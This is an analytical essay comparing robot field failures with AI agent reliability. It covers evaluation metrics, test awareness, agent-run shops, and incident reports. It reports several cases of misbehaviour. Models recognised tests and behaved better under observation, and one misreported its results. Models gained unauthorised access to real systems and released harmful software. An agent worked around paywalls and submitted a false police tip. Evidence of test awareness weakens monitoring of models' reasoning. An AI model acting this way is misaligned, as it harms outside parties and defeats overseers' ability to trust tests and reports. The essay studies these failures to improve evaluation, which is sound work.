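### When simulated scores carry over to real robots

Developers of learned policies rely heavily on simulation because testing on real robots is slow and people have to reset the scene. To check a simulator, they can run the same policies in simulation and on real robots and compare the results. Whether the simulator is accurate enough depends on what they want to predict.

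Suppose five policies succeed in 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of simulated attempts, and in 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 percent of real ones. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so the simulator ranks the policies correctly, but it underestimates how often they fail. The best policy fails in 10 percent of simulated attempts and 40 percent of real ones.

Even the simulator's ranking of policies may become less reliable once developers use it to choose among them, because they also select policies that exploit the simulator's simplifications, such as a gripper that never slips. A simulator may also predict well across a wide range of policies but badly among the best few, which are the ones a company would consider releasing. If two policies succeed in 94 and 96 percent of simulated attempts, a small error in the simulated friction could reverse their order.

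The details a test leaves out can matter more than those it includes. The policy in *RoboCasa-Shift* failed on blurred camera images. Developers who test only on clean images will not discover such a failure, however many attempts they run.

### What an average success rate hides

Two agents that each succeed in 60 percent of attempts can fail in different ways. One might always succeed at the same six tasks out of ten and always fail at the other four, while the other has a 60 percent chance at every task. A company can use the first agent for the six tasks and keep people on the rest, but it has to check everything the second one does. If each agent tries every task five times, the first succeeds all five times at 60 percent of the tasks, and the second at only about 8 percent.

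Rabanser and colleagues found four recurring concerns in how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems, and turned them into twelve metrics for AI agents.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether the actions come in the same order |
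| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Loss of accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Loss of accuracy when data formats or tool names change |
| | Prompt | Loss of accuracy when the same instruction has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
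| | Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rules |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence after every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

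Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4 percent of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits severe violations in 1 percent, though the first might misfile documents and the second might delete them. The paper's overall reliability score leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters, but the separate safety score can hide them too, so a buyer needs to see both the chance of a violation and its average severity.

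Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that require web browsing and work with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds or change bookings. Each model tried every task five times and also received five rewordings of each instruction. In a separate test, the researchers gave tools a 20 percent chance of failing.

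Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, the more open-ended of the two. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, though the benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Similarly, in the robot record, machines that kept to prepared routes or stations did better.

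The overall score conceals some large differences:

- Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but some did much worse after a harmless change of wording.
- Agents usually chose the same types of action from run to run but took them in a different order.
- Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.
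- Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

The finding on consistency needs some care because the metric doesn't distinguish reliable failure from reliable success. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore goes from the best possible score to the worst. This could explain part of the slow progress, and why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think low accuracy made some models' results more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks. A buyer may still prefer predictable failure to unpredictable success, but a developer shouldn't treat a score that falls for this reason as a step backwards.

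The study also used only one scaffold for each benchmark and relied on an older AI model, GPT-4o, to judge rule violations. The faults it introduced were simpler than many that companies face, such as a database moving to a new structure, so nearly perfect robustness scores may mean that the test was too easy.

Rabanser and colleagues do not calculate a mean time between failures for agents. In engineering, reliability is the probability of working without failure for a given time under given conditions. They argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents, because people disagree on what counts as a failure, nobody can list the tasks an agent will receive, and the software around it keeps changing. The robot records had the first problem too, and the RoboX team still produced useful figures by stating its definition of failure. A company could do the same for an agent with one job.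 Being unable to list the tasks is the harder problem, because a failure rate measured on refunds is a poor guide to how the agent would handle a legal complaint.

### When almost every agent passes

Researchers usually replace a benchmark once the best systems score close to 100 percent. Nadgir and colleagues kept using CORE-Bench after that point and found they could still learn a lot about reliability from it.

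Of the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks, 15 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key or unsolvable questions, and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as copying the result from an existing file. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems. τ-bench also had errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A wrong answer key can distort the reliability metrics, because it makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

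After the corrections, one agent solved all 39 tasks and several others missed only one. Nadgir and colleagues then ran five OpenAI models five more times each and asked for a confidence rating at the end of every run. The agents passed 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1 percent. They reported lower confidence when more of their commands had returned errors, although the number of errors was unrelated to success. None of the five models was better than random guessing at telling its successes from its failures.

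A company that asked people to check every low-confidence result would therefore waste most of their time and still miss many errors. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in recent models, but the two studies used different tasks, so good calibration on one kind of work may not carry over to another.

On CORE-Bench, the more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in how much computing they used. For consistency, this is some evidence against the view that accuracy and reliability improve separately, though the comparison covers only five models from one company. The link is partly arithmetic, because when an agent almost always succeeds, its results have little room to vary. The metric for consistent results rises from 0.64 at a success rate of 90 percent to 0.92 at 98 percent, and users still benefit from that consistency.

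The best agents did about as well when the subjects changed. The original benchmark used papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. Nadgir and colleagues made a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, and two of the best agents solved all 19. By the earlier formula, a perfect score on 19 tasks is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 15 percent.

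Equal scores could also come from failures on largely different tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1 percent of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of them. Someone who knew only the score would not know which tasks to keep away from the agent.

### Tests that a model recognises

RoboX could not detect that it was being tested. The people around a robot may change their behaviour in a test, as IHMC's operators did when a fall would not end the run, but its gears and sensors work the same way. An AI model, however, may find signs of a test in its instructions and surroundings, such as unusually tidy files or a suspiciously convenient chance to break the rules.

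*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes models' awareness of being tested as one of several trends that make them harder to oversee. In 96 percent of episodes in one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

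The 96 percent figure measures how often the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, not how often it behaved differently as a result. It may have dismissed the possibility or made the same decision anyway. The figure also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If the model raised the possibility just as often while doing real work, tests could still represent that work well.

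The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents behave differently in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions from real use. In each case, an agent partway through a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. This comparison is the software equivalent of checking a simulator against real robots. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when tested.

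Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI think models behave differently in tests and real use because of what they take the test to be about. For example, an agent that finds a folder it needs is off limits may look for a way in if it treats the situation as a test of persistence, but it will stop if it treats it as a test of respect for restrictions. In their experiment, telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose substantially improved their results, and telling them a wrong one made the results worse. The gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

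A smaller experiment found a more worrying change, in which a model behaved better when told it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a test that tempts a model to take a shortcut instead of solving the problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the test measured agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. These results come from a forum post based on a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

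The two findings are compatible because the added line disclosed both that it was a test and what it measured. Fable 5.2 also took few shortcuts in the rest of that test set, but it did take shortcuts in an ordinary programming task whose scoring had known flaws. If this pattern is real, results from an obvious test overstate how well the model behaves when a situation looks less like a test.

Running more tests does not correct this kind of error. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 7 percent of the situations it recognises as tests and in 34 percent of all others. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the testers will measure a rate of about 10 percent. Running 10,000 tests will make that estimate very precise, but the rate in real use will still be 34 percent.

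Testers often learn that a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, but this method is becoming less dependable. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. Such a model might recognise a test without any sign of it in the text. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when instructed to, though AISI has no figures on how often this happens in real use. Taylor and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

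Checks for shortcuts can also fail. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, and treats the resulting count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some cases. On peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 at first seemed so honest that the author suspected the grading software was raising false alarms. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

### What field tests and staged release can add

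The most direct way to make a test realistic is to run it where the system will work. *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger) followed a small company for ten months as it prepared a disinfection robot for use. The robot's ultraviolet lamps can harm people, so it has to switch them off when someone comes near.

The company used two kinds of field test. Two or three times a week, a developer tried to make the robot fail in a real building, for example by choosing awkward points on its route. This revealed unusual cases that the written risk assessment could have missed, and the team sometimes fixed the problem on the spot. When a feature seemed stable, the whole team spent a week on endurance tests, running the robot for long periods. The developers added the most useful cases from the informal tests to the formal ones. They introduced difficulties gradually,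 first testing whether a stationary robot could detect a person, then adding obstacles and movement.

Ortega and colleagues conclude that early work in real buildings narrowed the gap between development and use. This is plausible, but the evidence is test records and interviews with three developers, and there was no comparison team that stayed in the laboratory. The method also took a lot of work for such a small company, and its developers often did not fill in the test reports because it took too long.

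Software agents can go through similar steps. A company might first let an agent suggest actions that a person carries out, then let it make changes that are easy to undo, and only later give it access to payments. Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to unsupervised work. They note that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of tasks may be helpful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody checks its output.

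If an agent makes a serious error on average once in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 100 tasks has a 90 percent chance of revealing none. A trial of 3,000 tasks has a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one, and the company should expect about three, so the trial has to take place where people can catch or reverse them. Even if all 3,000 tasks go well, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.1 percent. At 100,000 tasks a day, that would be up to 100 serious errors daily.

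Some failures appear only at full scale, such as the surge of requests to Waymo's remote assistants during the power cut. People may also supervise less carefully as a trial goes on. In Violette and colleagues' robot arm experiment, nearly everyone bet confidently on the robot again after it had succeeded twice.

A staged release also comes too late for problems that begin inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that developers use new models internally, often long before release, while outside testers have usually seen only the final version. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It is trying to become such an evaluator, so it stands to gain from the proposal, but its point about timing is sound because a test of the finished model cannot prevent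 damage that an earlier version has already done.

A clean record applies only to the software version on which it was collected. Waymo's school-bus failures, for example, began with a software update. An agent's surroundings can also change even if the model does not, because other people update the websites, databases and tools it uses. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals after release.

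## What software agents have done outside tests

The public record of software agents at work is much less complete than the robots' logs. The best-documented cases are a few small businesses that agents ran as experiments, some tests in which agents acted on other people's computer systems, and engineers' accounts of large programming jobs. Few of them report a total, such as hours worked or tasks attempted, so they can show that a kind of failure happens but usually not how often.

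Companies also choose much of what the public learns about agents' failures. American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report crashes, but many accounts of misbehaving agents are voluntary. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Google's Gemini model entered three companies' websites during a test in May, and Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached the company. Claude appears often in the record because Anthropic, its developer, has published especially detailed accounts. This doesn't show that Claude fails more often than other models.

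The accounts don't share a definition of failure either, so nobody can add up the failures or compare them. A shop fails if it loses money, an incident report covers harm to outsiders, and a software team may count the changes it later has to undo.

The companies' private records are much more detailed. An agent's software can save every command and result, along with the model's written reasoning. Engineers can then change one piece of evidence in the saved record and rerun the model from that point. Builders of museum robots could not rerun an event this way because they could not recreate the crowd's behavior.

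### A shop run by an agent

Project Vend resembles a robot trial more than the other cases do, because one agent did the same job in the same place for weeks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the shop and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

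The agent received money and instructions to make a profit without going bankrupt. It could search the web, change prices, email Andon Labs and chat with its customers, who worked for Anthropic. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once.

The agent found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into discounts and free goods. In the terms used for robots, each of these errors was a failure event, and the loss over the month was a mission failure.

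The agent repeated some of these errors, which a human shopkeeper might make only once. An employee questioned the point of a 25 percent staff discount when 99 percent of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and objected when a real employee pointed this out. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It then recorded in its notes another invented event, a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff told it that the episode was an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal.

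Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended. It says parts of the set-up were deceptive, which may have contributed. Whatever the cause, the notes are a weak point, because an agent that depends on them may later treat an invented meeting as real. An hour-long test would probably have missed this failure, just as short robot tests miss memory leaks.

### What the second phase fixed

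Anthropic published a second account, *Project Vend* (2025), in December. By then the agent was running machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and it had lost money in only a few weeks of the later period. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, had replaced the first one. The agent now had a database of customers and orders, a web browser, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering, but a person still had to check every purchase.

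One of the most effective changes was a fixed procedure that required the agent to look up both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were realistic. The museum robot Chips had improved in a similar way when its engineers made it check the result of every task.

The engineers made several changes over the same period, so the account can't show how much each one contributed. Anthropic also acknowledges that the customers, its own staff, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so part of the improvement came from easier conditions.

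A second agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, helped less than one would conclude from discounts alone. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and in either case the shop gave up the full price of an item. The chief executive also approved about 89 percent of the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers.

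Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Two copies of a model are likely to miss the same errors, so they may check each other less well than two people with different experience would. Until the engineers wrote firmer instructions, the agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

The agents still made other mistakes, which people corrected. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which American law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper had no authority to hire, but after a report of shoplifting it offered a member of staff a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one employee's unsupported account of a vote and announced that a member of staff was now the chief executive. Anthropic says the agents still needed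 "a great deal of human support", some of it to stock shelves and some to resolve problems with customers, but it does not say how many times people intervened.

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal run the shop in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), exploiting a weakness that earlier customers had stopped exploiting. The shop's profits depended on its customers' good behaviour, whereas RHINO's visitors had tried to break the system and failed because the robot's safety did not depend on how they behaved.

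### A café and fifteen start-ups

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses. In spring 2026 it gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported a success after two weeks. By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026). On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned.

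Both reports may be accurate. Curiosity probably brought in some of the first customers, and two weeks was too short to show how many would return. The later figures also don't show that the agent was a bad manager, since nobody ran a similar café with a human manager for comparison.

In a trial that began on 30 November, Andon Labs had three models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. The STRANDS team had foreseen a similar problem with measuring robots by total system lifetime, which a robot could maximise by standing on its charger.

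Most new businesses would struggle to make a profit in 77 hours, whoever ran them. By the formula for clean records, 15 losses in 15 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to 18 percent. The uncertainty is greater than that because the results of five businesses run by the same model are not independent. The trial is still useful because it reports the total number of attempts and allowed no hidden help.

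Agents look much more capable in simulated shops. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, they run an imaginary vending business for a year. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one in the trial, finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. The scores are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in length and kind. One important difference is that a simulator has to supply customers, and none of Astra's five real businesses found any.

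### Tests that reached real systems

The most serious incidents were three in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, which Anthropic reported in July 2026 after reviewing 141,006 runs. The models were doing a common security exercise, in which they had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The tests were supposed to be sealed off from the world, and the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access.

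Anthropic published a longer analysis in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The first search had missed some runs, and the company found a fourth incident while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs, and each run included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

To find out why the models had carried on, the researchers reran them from points partway through the first three incidents they had found. They edited the evidence and counted how often the model continued the attack.

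| Model | What it misjudged | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Said that real systems were simulated | Stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable |
| Internal research model | Concluded that it was using a copy of the whole internet | Usually carried on, although it had stopped in the original run |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Assumed that a real company was part of the exercise | Attacked much less often when clues showed it had no permission |

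The models found evidence that did not fit the exercise, but interpreted it in a way that let them continue. An invented example shows how much the interpretation matters. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that its surroundings are simulated, and then finds three independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, which RHINO used to work out its position, the agent's confidence should fall to 41 percent, and to 7 percent after five such signs. If the agent explains each sign away as part of the simulation, its confidence stays at 95 percent however many it finds.

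Anthropic has some direct evidence of such bias. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same results without the preceding work were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Besides reaching the wrong conclusion, Mythos 5 noted several times that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. A careful agent would have considered what the step would do if they were real. In this run, the model released harmful software to the public, and 15 outside systems installed it.

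Opus 4.7 made a different error, which shows that an agent can know it is dealing with a real target and still be wrong about what it may do. It correctly recognised that the company was real, but it almost never questioned whether it had permission, because the company could be reached from the exercise and had the same name as the fictional target.

The internal research model ended the attack immediately when it realised that its surroundings were real. In most reruns, however, it carried on, so a single recovery is weak evidence of how an agent usually behaves.

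During a test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but had no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems. A driverless car that can't continue is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop, but the test gave the agent no equivalent option.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 percent rate may not apply to real systems. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything and extra safeguards are active.

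### A false tip to the police

Agents with harmless instructions have also taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these cases into four groups, in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a fee or special access, or bypassed the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the security incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

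In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip through the online form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page had no description of a suspect. Police later found the tip marked as spam, and investigators had never received it.

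Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model seemed to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the model had failed to distinguish an exercise from a message that a person might act on. Its instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Lists of prohibitions usually leave such gaps in an open world. A ban on submitting any form would have prevented the tip, but it would also have prevented many useful tasks, such as searching a library catalogue.

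Most of the other cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". For example, when a government website charged for its data, an agent working on a statistics project found a way to get the data without paying. The agent treated the charge as part of the problem to solve, when it should have stopped or gone back to its user.

Persistence is hard to remove because agents also need it. Programmers want an agent to try another approach when it gets an error message, and the museum robot Chips became more dependable by backing out and trying its charging socket again. But a website's fee differs from a missed socket because it is a condition set by the site's owner. An agent that can't tell such a condition from an obstacle will cause more trouble as it gets better at working around both.

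### One in 23,501 or one in five

Two of the incident reports give the total number of runs. Anthropic had identified six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 it reviewed, or one in 23,501, before it found the fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs in a separate test by Britain's AISI. That is 21 percent, with a plausible range of roughly 11 to 35 percent.

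The second rate is almost 5,000 times the first, but they measure different things. The larger set contains every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, including many in which it may never have tried. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model access. AISI also tested only one model, on a difficult task. Neither rate applies to an agent that handles invoices. A company would need to know how often its own agents meet an obstacle they could get round by forbidden means, and how often they do so.

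The number of incidents found also depends on who reviews the records. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that such cases are rare in Anthropic's records, but Claude may share blind spots with the models whose transcripts it reviewed.

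Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards caught all of them except the Mythos 5 case, where the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. But engineers designed the newer monitors already knowing what had gone wrong, so the next unfamiliar case will be a harder test.

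### Paid projects and everyday programming

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary work because it gives agents real projects that freelancers have done for pay. An agent passes a project if its result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

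The best score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the share of failed projects fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent. Both figures describe the same progress, but a client who has to deal with the failures will care more about the failure rate, while someone asking what agents can now do will care more about the rise in the score.

The index is still a test, even though its projects are real. A person has already completed each project, so nobody is waiting for the agent's result or loses money if it is poor. A pass rate also counts a slightly clumsy design as the same failure as deleting the client's files. On the other hand, a client may be satisfied with work below a professional's standard, or may get an acceptable result by asking for one correction. The index doesn't measure how much help an agent would need on the job.

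*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per programmer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging, because one might expect hurried work to contain more errors.

If output doubles and the share of changes reversed stays the same, the number of reversals doubles too. A team that used to make 1,000 changes a month and reverse 20 would now make 2,000 and reverse 40. Counting reversals captures only the problems that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. It leaves out errors that reviewers caught earlier and errors that nobody has found. The programmers remained responsible for the code, so the study measures people working with AI, much as Sentry's success rate measures the vehicle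 and its crew together.

### Large rewrites in days or months

The clearest successes come from rewriting existing programs. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved it to another language, Rust, in 11 days. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports that GitHub used agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of that work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000, or at most 15 cents a line.

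One person could not have checked the Bun rewrite by reading it. An engineer working ten hours a day would have to read more than one line every second to finish all 535,000 lines in 11 days. Most of the checking in a project like this has to be automatic.

A rewrite is unusually easy to check automatically because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Developers of large programs also accumulate test suites, which are small programs that check whether a given input produces the right output. Tests for a program like Bun can be written in JavaScript, so they work no matter what language the program itself is written in. The agent changes some code, runs the tests, reads which ones failed and tries again.

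The retry formula for robots shows why testing and repairing code is so effective. Suppose a rewrite has 5,000 parts and the agent gets 96 percent of them right at first, leaving 200 wrong. If the tests detect 95 percent of those errors and the agent eventually repairs every error they detect, only ten remain. Without tests, all 200 would stay in the program until a user ran into them. A failed attempt also does little harm, because the agent can restore the earlier version of a file, whereas an agent running a shop can't take back a metal cube it has sold at a loss.

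The supervising engineer has to do what the tests can't, which is to choose the task, divide it up, notice when the agents are going wrong and decide when the result is good enough to release. An agent might, for example, weaken a test to make it pass, and the test results alone would not reveal this. The ten errors left in the example would all be in behaviour that no test covers, so users could still find them after release.

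These projects show that agents can do very large jobs reliably when the goal is precise, the checks are quick and mistakes can be undone. They are weaker evidence of how often agents succeed at rewrites, because engineers have less reason to write about failed attempts. The accounts also don't record how often the engineer had to step in.

### The cases in the robots' categories

Most of the failures fit the categories that engineers have used for robots.

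| Category | Software agents | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A wrongly configured test environment left internet access open | Four phone-packing robots stopped when memory ran out |
| Misreading the situation | Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that a real company was part of an exercise | A Cruise taxi classified a frontal collision as a side impact |
| People | Customers talked the shop's agent into discounts | Visitors pushed RoboX robots out of position |
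| Recovery | Nobody noticed the false police tip for 72 days | Nobody reset TritonBot's failed computer for three weeks |

Recovery was slow in the Philadelphia case partly because nothing had visibly stopped. A robot that runs into a wall stays there until someone comes, but the agent submitted its form and went on to other pages. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny, and the police learned of it in October. If investigators had taken the tip seriously, any harm would already have been done by then. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for the delay.

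Many cases belong in more than one category. The security incidents required both an open internet connection and a model that misread its situation. In July Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. RoboX's builders had faced a similar choice about how to classify the failures of robots that got lost after a push.

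The choice of category affects the remedy. Closing the open connection is enough if that was the cause, but if the cause was the misreading, the same model may make the same error wherever it legitimately has internet access, as Mythos 5 did in the British test. Anthropic has tightened its test environments and is changing how it trains its models.

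## Whether the robot record predicts how software agents will fail

Almost any agent failure will fit one of the robots' categories once people know what happened. A company that is about to give an agent access to its customers' accounts needs a prediction instead. The robot record supports one only through an argument with four steps:

1. Robots failed far more often in the field than their tests had suggested.
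2. Much of the gap came from open surroundings, long running times and people, not from having a body.
3. Software agents face the same three conditions.
4. Agents' test scores will therefore overstate their reliability in use. The extra failures will come mostly from rare situations, handovers between agents and people, and errors that nobody notices.

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made a similar comparison in October 2025. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that people could borrow a lot from the history of self-driving. For example, they could look for the agents' equivalent of the remote workers passengers never see, or of the traffic cones people put on robotaxis.

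### How much of the trouble came from having a body

Few projects measured the same robot on the same task before and after deployment. RoboX went to work before its testing had finished, and the STRANDS team could compare its field results only with a target of 15 days because it had no test result. Most of the evidence that robots performed better in tests than in the field consists of engineers' accounts of what surprised them. These accounts are a biased sample, because builders have less to write about when a robot works as expected. The finding that robots perform worse in the field is well supported, but nobody can use these records to convert an agent's test score into a field score.

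Many failures were mechanical, like those of the tyres and wheel sensors in the 34-month log. Software agents have no such parts, which is an objection to the second step. But other machines had mostly non-mechanical problems. Only 176 of RoboX's 4,086 critical failures (4 percent) arose outside its two computers, computing and network faults started most of the incidents in the phone-packing fleet, and Exponent found no hardware failure in the Cruise collision.

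RoboX's log also weakens the argument because some of the gap between tests and use came from immature software, which has little to do with bodies or open worlds. The interaction computer caused 79 percent of the critical failures, largely because its software was new, and much of that software would probably have crashed in an empty room too. Only 12 percent of the critical failures came from robots getting lost after people pushed them.

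A weaker version of the second step still holds, that many of the robots' failures could also have happened to a system without a body. Agents also run on new software, so they will probably share this problem at first. But ordinary engineering can fix immature software, so part of the agents' gap should close as products age, even if the agents get no better at rare situations.

### Copies, resets and updates

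Developers can run many copies of an agent at once, which removes one of the main reasons robot tests were too short. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt takes five minutes, one robot would need 250 hours, while 1,000 copies of an agent would need 15 minutes.

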